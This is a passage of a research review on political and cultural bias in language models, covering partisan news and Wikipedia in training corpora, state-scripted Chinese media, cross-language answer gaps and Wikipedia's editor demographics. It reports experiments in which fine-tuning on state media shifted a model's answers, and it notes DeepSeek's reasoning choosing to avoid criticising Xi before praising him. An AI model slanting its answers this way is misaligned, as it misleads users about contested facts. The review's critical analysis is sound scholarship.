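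Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both covered the federal government, climate and China a lot. Left-leaning documents had more coverage of minority rights, housing and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones had more of taxes, guns, Christianity and abortion law.

The team tested the labelling models on 2,923 news articles rated by people with postgraduate training in politics or related subjects. One model matched the human rating for only 71% of them. It correctly labelled 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, which would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is. The published error rates imply that it wrongly labelled about 93 articles as left-leaning and 105 as right-leaning, so errors like these would not create a left lean where none existed.

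The model's error rates may differ on ordinary web pages. It labelled about 10% of the neutral news articles as partisan. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the share of partisan documents in the table, so the model must make fewer on web text, much of which is computer code, arithmetic or casual chat. The direction of the imbalance is therefore more certain than its size.

In the earlier version of the analysis, blogs supplied the most political text, and established news outlets made up a larger share of the left-leaning text than of the right-leaning text. In the newer version, partisan documents from 94 news outlets made up about 1.3% of all documents in Olmo 3's main corpus and 1.6% in Falcon's. Political documents made up 5.4% of the pretraining corpora on average, so these outlets supplied perhaps a quarter of the political text.

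In the three corpora with web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of those documents. This is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79%, were left-leaning. The team counted an outlet as left-leaning if more of its rated articles leaned left than right, even by a narrow margin.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 contested topics in C4, an older web corpus. It reports a strong progressive lean on gender equality, gay and transgender rights, and abortion, but a rough balance on economic topics. Ceron and colleagues did find an economic lean in Olmo 2's main corpus, where 76% of the sampled documents that took a side on free-market policies opposed them. The two studies agree about social issues, but they used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth about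 economics.

The mix of news may be changing as publishers block crawlers. Among 153 American news and political outlets, Dewey Square Group's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* found the strictest blocks at centre-left outlets and those with high ratings for factual accuracy. If developers respect the blocks, new articles in their corpora will lean further right. The source is a press release from a consultancy with Democratic ties, but its finding about accuracy matches what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found on a much larger set of websites.

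### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions of the documents with those of the models in eight policy areas: the welfare state, environmental protection, minority rights and gender equality, international cooperation, free markets, spending cuts, limits on migration, and law and order. The positions of both were mostly left-leaning. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between their positions was 0.88, compared with 0.87 in the earlier version. This means that the policies with the strongest support in the documents generally also had the strongest support in the model.

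These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only eight policies. The plausible range was 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia.

A model's positions can also correlate highly with a corpus's just because the two take the same sides. Suppose a corpus supports four policies, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, opposes three, with scores of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, and is neutral on one. If a model takes the same sides but reverses the order of the strengths within each side, so that it scores 0.8 where the corpus scores 0.2, the correlation is still 0.64. Any left-leaning source of opinions, including the people who write post-training examples, could produce a similar result.

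A bigger problem is that the corpora are almost identical on this measure. Their positions correlate at 0.96 on average, and at 0.997 between Pythia's corpus (the Pile) and Falcon's (RefinedWeb). A model would therefore match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Falcon's correlation with its corpus was 0.88 and Pythia's was only 0.66, a difference that such similar corpora can't explain. The team attributes Pythia's result to its many invalid answers.

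Ceron and colleagues did not change any training data, and they state that their correlations do not establish cause.

Rozado's is the only one of these results that connects Wikipedia in particular to a model's political associations. Rozado used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. He built embeddings from Wikipedia alone and measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words. He then did the same with OpenAI's embeddings and found a mild to moderate correlation between the two sets of measurements.

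He argues that OpenAI's models could not have influenced the Wikipedia of 2022, so Wikipedia most likely influenced them, but he accepts that something else could have influenced both. News is an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors rely on it and OpenAI's corpus almost certainly contains it. If newspapers often mention a senator alongside the word "scandal", the senator's name will end up near that word in both sets of embeddings, whether or not OpenAI used Wikipedia.

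### Training models on partisan text

Feng and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They gave existing models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text, from news outlets in some versions and online forums in others. They then tested the models on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire that scores economic and social views separately. The models' scores generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though most shifts were small.

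The added text also affected how well the models detected hate speech, a practical task that doesn't involve giving political opinions. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on groups such as white people and men.

Newer experiments have had similar results. *From Data to Model in Bias* analyses C4, fine-tunes models, and concludes that political bias in a web corpus can spread to a model's output. CSMaP's *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports a similar effect from extra training on news scripted by the Chinese government.

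These experiments show that political text can change a model's opinions, but not how much the text in an ordinary corpus changes them. The models in Feng and colleagues' study were small and are now very old. As in many of the experiments with false text, the added text was far more concentrated than it would be in ordinary pretraining, where political documents also contradict each other.

### Finished models do not all lean the same way

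Researchers often infer the cause of models' political leanings from the leanings themselves. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model it tested fell in the economically left and socially libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. It suggests that the models lean alike because they learned from similar web text. But developers also use similar post-training methods, which could explain the similarity just as well.

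The questionnaires are also unreliable. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites several studies in which a model's answer depended on the wording of the question. Even changing "agree or disagree" to "disagree or agree" can change the answer.

Tests that use news give less uniform results. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order. The smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced the most left-leaning text, at 44% to 54% of their output. The largest Qwen2.5 model was to the right of the smaller ones. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 leaned right, with 63% and 66% of their output on that side, and Meta's Llama 3 models leaned right more moderately.

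*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related test in which four models were asked to write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events. The researchers then measured how closely the summaries resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Summaries by Google's Gemini tended to lean right, and those by OpenAI's GPT slightly left.

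The exact percentages should be treated with caution. *When Bigger Isn't Better* classed at most 22% of any model's output as centrist even though the input was balanced, so its scoring may have labeled too much text as partisan. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same scoring was used for all of them. If shared web text were the main influence on every kind of political output, Gemma and Qwen should have been more alike. A model may also give left-leaning answers to a questionnaire and still write right-leaning summaries, since choosing which facts to keep from a news story is a different task from stating an opinion.

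### Does the lean come from pretraining or post-training?

Rozado notes that base models show no strong ideology on political tests, while the same kinds of models do after post-training, a finding he calls paradoxical. The leanings therefore seem to come from post-training. That would weaken his own argument about Wikipedia, since models are trained on most of their Wikipedia text during pretraining.

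The difficulty is that base models are bad at answering questionnaires. They continue text and often ignore instructions. Suppose a test runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and a model's real tendency would put it at −5. If it answers 80% of the questions at random, its expected score is

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

and it looks almost neutral. Rozado acknowledges that researchers have found problems with measuring bias in base models. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2026 study which concluded that surveys do not work on them at all, because the answers vary too much with the wording.

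Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, avoided some of these problems. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short accounts of a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. Each model had to choose A or B, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two letters. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, to exclude models that preferred one letter.

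Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Preferences mostly appeared after post-training, and in six of the seven families attitudes to China moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from neutral about China in its base version to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training. Qwen's developers had trained the base model largely on Chinese text, so its neutrality counts against the idea that a corpus automatically passes on its country's point of view.

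It is still only indirect evidence about left and right, because the questions were about countries. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six out of seven could be a coincidence. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have leanings that their questions did not reveal.

Ceron and colleagues found such leanings in base models. The base version of Olmo 3 mostly took the same sides as the finished versions, but more weakly, and its position on two of the eight policies was not statistically significant. Its positions had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the mid-training corpus, and the next version's positions had a correlation of 0.96 with those in its example conversations. They conclude that the link between data and opinions exists before post-training. Olmo was the only family with data for every stage, so the pattern may not hold for others.

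Lerner and Yvon measured how well five base models and their five post-trained counterparts predicted texts from political parties, rather than asking the models questions. The texts included election manifestos, parliamentary speeches and European Parliament debates. The measure matters in practice because a model that predicts a text badly is also more likely to translate it badly.

The researchers ranked five groups of parties by how well each model predicted their manifestos, which were in ten languages. A group scored 4 if it always came first and 0 if it always came last, so equal treatment would give every group a 2. Social democrats scored 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties scored 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives scored 2.4 to 3.1, higher than parties to the left of the social democrats, which scored 1.5 to 2.2. The models predicted mainstream parties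 best, rather than simply favoring the left.

Post-training hardly changed the pattern. In the European Parliament data, the perplexities of base models and their post-trained versions for each party had a correlation of 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining. They are probably right, but a model can predict a party's speeches well without leaning toward its politics. The largest base model they tested, from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, needed an average of 521 bits to encode a speech in parliament by Portugal's Socialists, where fewer bits mean better prediction. It needed 592 for the far-right party Chega, 596 for the conservative CDS and 598 for the left-wing Livre. The Socialists governed Portugal from 2015 to 2024, and a governing party's language may be more conventional than that of small opposition parties on the left or right.

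The findings conflict less than the researchers' conclusions do. A base model can continue a socialist pamphlet or a conservative newspaper column and has no fixed political viewpoint. Its corpus contains more of some kinds of political writing than others, and probably makes left-leaning answers somewhat more likely when the prompt gives no hint of a viewpoint. Post-training then teaches the model to answer in one consistent voice. The example conversations used to post-train Olmo 2 contained nearly twelve left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so that voice could easily lean further left than the base model did. Post-training seems to have given Qwen a preference that was not detectable before.

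Other language models generate many of the example conversations used in post-training, so a political lean that enters at this stage may have started in the web text that another company's model was trained on.

Researchers could measure how much the pretraining corpus and the post-training data each contribute to a model's political leaning by changing the political balance of each separately and comparing the finished models. Ceron and colleagues suggest testing the effect of changes to the data as a next step. A university group could try this with Olmo's public data and a small model. Changing only the news articles, or only Wikipedia and its copies, would be the first direct test of whether the slant of those sources reaches a model through pretraining.

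## Does state control of news change what models say?

State control of news probably does change what models say, mostly in the language of the country concerned. Extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state made one model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Commercial chatbots also give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and similar gaps exist for other countries with little press freedom. Nobody outside the companies can trace those answers to particular training data, so the link between state media and commercial chatbots is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

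Most of the evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The team came from five American universities and included members of CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media, AI and politics. They ran six studies of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication.

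### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

China's Publicity Department scripts some news articles, and the same wording appears in newspapers, apps and reposts. Researchers searched for such text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared each document with a collection of scripted articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

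*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the method. The researchers split every text into overlapping runs of five words and calculated the cosine similarity between texts. If no run occurs twice in the same text, this is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document × runs in article)

A document counted as a match if its overlap with a scripted article was 0.2 or above, so a web page and an article with 400 runs each would need at least 80 in common. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched.

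The test could match an independent report that quotes a long official statement, so a match isn't necessarily propaganda. It also misses completely reworded official stories.

The team points out that the matching documents' 1.64% share of the corpus is 41 times that of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio overstates the difference because they counted state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Those make up about 0.2% of the corpus, which is five times Wikipedia's 0.04%. Giving Wikipedia extra weight in a commercial model's training data would lower the ratio further.

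The 12% figure matters more for anyone trying to remove this material, because a developer who dropped every known government and news site would still keep most of the matching documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers also filter Russian-language text by topic, because Russia systematically suppresses content that contradicts the official account.

Censorship also changes a corpus by keeping text out of it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) argues that China's block on Wikipedia shrank the Chinese edition's audience and strengthened its local rival, Baidu Baike, which reviews every edit before publication. Researchers then increasingly trained Chinese language models on Baidu Baike, partly because it was larger. CulturaX contains about two and a half times as many pages from Baidu's sites as from Chinese Wikipedia.

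### Phrases that commercial models can finish

The team tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic had removed state media from their training data. They took 2,000 phrases of 20 words, 1,000 distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from the general Chinese web. They gave five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the first half of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. The continuations matched for between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones.

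The standard for a correct completion was fairly loose. According to *Memorization Evidence*, an answer passed if correcting it took character edits totaling less than 40% of its length, so a 20-character ending could contain seven mistakes. Official slogans are also formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen, but to guess well it would need to have read a lot of similar prose. The result is good evidence that the companies trained their models on this kind of text, but it doesn't show how much they used or whether it changed the models' answers about politics.

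### Adding the text to a model's training

In the third study, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable. If the training had no effect, each version's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time.

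After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version won nearly 80% of the comparisons in Chinese. The researchers give an example in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The retrained model denied it and called the country's socialist system "a form of democratic system that fully reflects people's democracy".

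*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted state news and then general web text. Part of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text, which is unsurprising for a model that had learned mostly from English. The extra effect of the scripted articles must come from something about those articles.

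The effect was weaker when the researchers asked in English. It also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. These languages share some tokens with Chinese, so training on one also changes how the model handles the others.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data, so it provides the only direct evidence that state-coordinated text causes more favourable answers. State-media text was far more concentrated in the added data than in CulturaX, where a model would have to train on about 390,000 Chinese documents to encounter 6,400 that match state media. The researchers urge caution because text added at the end of training has more influence than text seen earlier. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective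 in each answer could produce the same figure as a complete change of opinion.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same material, which is mostly in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team put 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, asking, for example, whether a named politician is a good leader. Nine people compared the answers without knowing the language of each question, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rate for questions about other countries as 52.8%, which the researchers consider no different from chance.

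The model is unlikely to be simply more polite or positive in Chinese, because its answers about other governments should then have been more favourable too. Using an American model also makes Chinese regulation a less likely explanation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and a Chinese model might give favourable answers because of those rules alone.

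Since the researchers chose the language of each question, the study shows that the language changes the answer, but it can't show why. A model might infer that someone writing in Chinese lives in China and would prefer an answer more favorable to the government. OpenAI's post-training might have covered political questions more thoroughly in English. Chinese writers might also be patriotic of their own accord, although this is hard to separate from state control when censors decide which opinions about the government stay online.

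A model's answers can also differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with censorship or government-scripted news. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model relies more on texts in the language of the prompt, and that Turkish documents may favour Turkey's position on the Aegean islands while Greek documents may favour Greece's.

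*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) confirms in a much broader comparison that language matters. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages, arguing for a position, arguing against it and then writing neutrally. The study measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its arguments for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. The pattern was similar in all 11 models, and language mattered most for democracy and gender.

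These results partly support Waight and colleagues. No language leaned the same way on every topic, which is further evidence that answers in Chinese aren't more positive in general. But the differences between languages didn't match known cultural differences any better than chance, so most of them have no simple explanation, and a gap between Chinese and English answers isn't in itself a sign of state media influence. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. One Chinese answer beside one English answer is therefore very weak evidence, and a useful comparison needs hundreds of questions.

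The researchers wrote the 828 questions themselves, and most people don't ask chatbots questions such as whether the central bank is democratic. For the fifth study, they used questions from real people, including 822 Chinese political queries sent to ChatGPT. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's government in nearly 75% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o.

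Here the judges were language models, and GPT-4o judged its own answers. That would distort the result only if the judge treated the Chinese and English answers differently, perhaps because machine translation had changed their tone. The human ratings in the fourth study make it unlikely that the judging produced the whole gap, but those ratings covered only GPT-3.5 and different questions. So the direction of the gap is well supported, but the exact percentages for the other models are less so.

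### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, researchers looked for the same pattern outside China, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Most text in each language was therefore probably written under that country's press laws. The researchers asked about 135 political questions per country in English and in the national language, then compared the difference between the two sets of answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

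Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable in the national language than in English 75% of the time for countries rated "very serious" on the index, and 54% of the time for those rated "good". In some of the freest countries, the English answers were slightly more favourable. This counts against the patriotism explanation, because if people everywhere wrote more kindly about their own government in their own language, free countries should show the gap too.

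The result is still a correlation, as the researchers say. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and they may have more text online. The English baseline is another difficulty, because much of the English text about closed countries comes from foreign reporters and human rights groups, who have good reason to be critical. A large gap might therefore come partly from harsh English answers, and the comparison can't show which set of answers is closer to the truth.

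### The replication on newer models

Nature took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by the time it was published, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated their tests in 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With China added to the original 37 countries, press freedom and the favourability gap had a correlation of −0.89, so press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% (0.89 squared) of the variation in the gap between countries. The relationship would be much weaker for single answers, because averaging over many questions removes most of the noise.

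*Model Audit* reports a new comparison of answers in Chinese and English from nine models made by five companies. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own, though judges trained on similar text could still make the same mistakes.

The smallest gap needs some care. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, but this was because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model in each language a strength s and estimates the chance that A's answer will be judged more favourable than B's:

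P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, which means its answer would be the more favourable one in about 98% of comparisons with an average opponent. A test that measures only the gap between languages would have ranked it the least affected of the nine models.

Among other differences, the replication left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other response. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's results leave out about a third of the questions, very possibly the most sensitive ones.

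Newer models also completed more of the distinctive state phrases, but some of that increase may come from the method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. They then looked for the best match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply had more chances to match.

An answer can also be more favourable without being propaganda. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda", which overstates the results. The researchers compared pairs of answers, so an answer could count as more favourable and still be critical. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, checked how often five prominent models repeated documented Kremlin narratives or cited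 known propaganda outlets. The rates were much lower than earlier, smaller studies had suggested, especially for questions an ordinary person might ask about Ukraine.

### Do models favour their home countries?

A government could also influence models through the companies that make them. For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek and a model from the French company Mistral to rate world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

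All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively, so the ratings did not simply reflect each model's country of origin. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the others did. DeepSeek's was the only one to rate Xi Jinping positively overall, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of the countries and regions tested.

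DeepSeek rated Xi and China more highly in Chinese than in English, especially in the simplified characters used in mainland China. GPT-4o's ratings changed with language in much the same way. The researchers conclude that models probably inherit views from their data, including a Western view of China from English text.

DeepSeek's written reasoning points to a second cause. Before rating Xi, the model wrote that it had to be extremely careful and should avoid commenting on his domestic policies. Its answer then expressed resolute support for his leadership. This looks like the result of post-training or an instruction from the developer, rather than of training on news alone. The tests date from March 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's strongly favourable English answers suggest that the company's models have since changed.

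The two causes are difficult to separate because a company's home country usually determines both. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English and so probably learned from a larger share of Russian text than a model like Claude. Its developer also works under Russian law. Bladon and Bent's results for Qwen 2.5 point to post-training, but their questions were about conflicts between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked mostly about leaders and institutions. A model's answers could express opinions on one subject and not the other.

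### Why free state media may gain

Newspapers that depend on subscriptions have good reason to put their articles behind paywalls and block crawlers. A government that runs a news outlet to spread its views has reason to keep the articles free, because it has already paid for them and wants as many readers as possible. As more independent publishers restrict access, state media will tend to make up a larger share of the news that anyone can collect for free, even if governments publish no more than before.

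Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million articles by state outlets from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora built from Common Crawl. They classed state outlets as "controlled" if the government controls their content, and classed public broadcasters such as the BBC as "independent". In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

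That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives a rather different picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets hardly grew as a share of the web text, while independent ones almost disappeared from it. Most of that decline happened from late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of crawlers. The figures reflect blocking rather than paywalls, since the BBC and its counterparts are mostly free to read. The count excludes private newspapers, which use paywalls most.

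The labels also affect the result. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, and in 2025 the label for the American agency behind Voice of America changed from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises substantially, from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. More than half of those Uyghur pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the dataset, come from controlled outlets. The figure for Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, all from independent outlets. The Chinese figure is only 0.2%, about the same as the share of CulturaX that both matches state media and comes from known government or news sites. Most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites, so Li and colleagues' figures are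 probably too low for any country where people widely repost official news.

There can also be far more text available from one side of a conflict than from the other. For a comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state media, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. Private and foreign newspapers also cover the war, so a model doesn't depend on these two sources alone.

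Free articles are equally easy for a chatbot to find when it searches the web. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state media and asked which country various disputed territories belong to. Because they controlled which documents each model saw, this experiment, like the one with Llama 2, can show cause and effect. The articles moved answers towards the claims of the country that published them, and articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

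Supplying state media to older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, lowered their agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised it in 7 of 8, which is unsurprising because the answers were also scored against Wikipedia. When the researchers supplied articles from all the countries claiming a territory, a model's answers in different languages agreed with each other more often but with Wikipedia less often.

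## Which cultures and languages do these sources leave out or misrepresent?

State control of the press is one reason models treat countries differently, and who writes the text is another. Most Wikipedia editors are men, many live in rich countries, and much of the English-language news in training corpora is American. Models tend to give Western answers to questions about values and to write American English, but researchers have at most linked these tendencies to whole corpora, not to Wikipedia or news alone. Wikipedia's influence is easiest to see in small languages, where one careless editor can write a large part of the text available for training.

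### Who edits Wikipedia

Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of Wikipedia's editors are men, 14% are women and 5% identify as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The total is above 100% because people could choose several answers. In the United States, women make up around 16–18% of editors. The figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* survey, which ran in March and April 2024.

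Surveys count only the people who respond, and men and women may not be equally likely to respond. The Signpost looked at the raw data from a different survey in 2024 and found a somewhat more balanced ratio. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) instead used public information about the most active editors of selected articles. Of 800 article-editor pairs, 14.2% had an editor who publicly identified as female. That is close to the Foundation's figure, but the match may be partly coincidental, because the count misses women who keep their gender private and can include an editor more than once if they are active on several articles.

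In 67.9% of the same pairings, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. The study covered mostly English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, so the percentage does not describe Wikipedia as a whole. The closest figures to a worldwide count are much older. In 2011, according to Wikipedia's own page on its editors, 20% of editors lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with 3%, was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America.

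According to Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) in *Wikipedia at 25*, 45% of Wikipedia's more than 600,000 active users work on the English edition, and the rest are spread across the other 341 editions. Active users are people with an account who have made an edit in the last 30 days.

### Who and what gets an article

In June 2024, almost 400,000 of English Wikipedia's biographies, about 20%, were of women. It is hard to say what that share should be, because for most of history few women could hold the offices and jobs that get people into the newspapers and history books that Wikipedia's editors rely on.

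Comparing men and women in the same job partly avoids this problem. ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (2026) reports a study of biology professors at 146 American research universities in which the women were more likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography. This contrasts with the case of the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no article until she won a Nobel Prize in 2018 and was for years a standard example of the encyclopedia's neglect of women in science. The study covers one subject in one country, so it cannot show that the gap has closed elsewhere. But because Wikipedia's editors are still mostly men, it does suggest that the makeup of the editors does not determine whom the articles cover.

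Coverage also varies widely by region. Using 2012 data, the Oxford Internet Institute mapped 3.3 million Wikipedia articles with geographical coordinates, in 44 language editions. Slightly more than half were about places, people and events inside a circle around Europe that covered about 2.5% of the world's land. Europe had about a tenth of the world's people at the time.

A new map might look fairer without being much more informative, because programs now write many of the articles about places. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles, with 6.1 million at the start of 2025. It has few active editors, and most of its articles come from Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson that turns database entries into short texts, mainly about species and places. An article about a river in Chad may give its coordinates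 but nothing about the people who fish in it. A developer who judged the Cebuano edition by its article count would badly overestimate how much it could teach a model about the Philippines.

### Where the English-language news comes from

Five of the ten largest websites in C4 were news outlets. Four were American (the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *Forbes* and *HuffPost*) and one was British (*The Guardian*).

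In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's pages came from by locating the servers that hosted a sample of them. About 51% were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages on American servers, there were 34 on servers in India, one in the Philippines, and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The method exaggerates the gap, because a newspaper in Lagos can rent space on an American server. The sample also includes all kinds of web pages, not only news. Even so, these errors would have to be enormous for Nigeria's true share of the pages to be close to its share of the world's English speakers.

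If a country's own newspapers are mostly missing from the training data, a model learns about the country from foreign reporting, which tends to cover wars, elections and floods. Even if every report were accurate, the model would still learn little about the country's ordinary politics, schools or pop music.

Much of the news in Rahman's Pashto corpus comes from organisations with headquarters abroad, although their Pashto journalists know the region. The biggest single news source is Azadi Radio, with 720,871 documents, about a quarter of the total. It is part of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the American government funds. Voice of America, the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle also supplied tens or hundreds of thousands of documents. The corpus also over-represents the Kandahari and Yousafzai varieties of Pashto and has too little of the Pashto spoken in Peshawar and Waziristan,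 in Pakistan.

### Whose values do models express?

The best-known attempt to place models on a map of cultures is by Yan Tao and colleagues, published in 2024. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from large international surveys, on matters such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Political scientists use the answers to these questions to place each country on a chart with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The researchers put the models on the same chart and measured the distance from each model to each country:

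distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

All five models gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. A model evidently learns something about other cultures' values even if it does not express them by default.

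The study tested finished models, so it cannot separate Wikipedia or news from the rest of the corpus, or the corpus from post-training.

In 2025, Ariba Khan and colleagues also challenged the method, showing that a model's apparent cultural alignment could change a lot with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and prompts telling it to adopt a culture had erratic effects. These results are a good reason to distrust any exact cultural distance between GPT-4o and, say, Jordan, but they do not show that the models' average position was unbiased. Amayuelas and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because they show that a model writing in Arabic does not automatically answer as most Arabs would.

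### Beer after prayer

Tarek Naous and colleagues tested cultural knowledge more directly in 2024, in *Having Beer after Prayer?* They collected 628 Arabic prompts from natural text and more than 20,000 names of people, foods, drinks, places and other things, each associated with either Arab or Western culture. A prompt might mention going out for a drink after the sunset prayer and leave the drink blank. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to Arab and Western words:

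Western preference = comparisons in which the Western word is more probable / all comparisons

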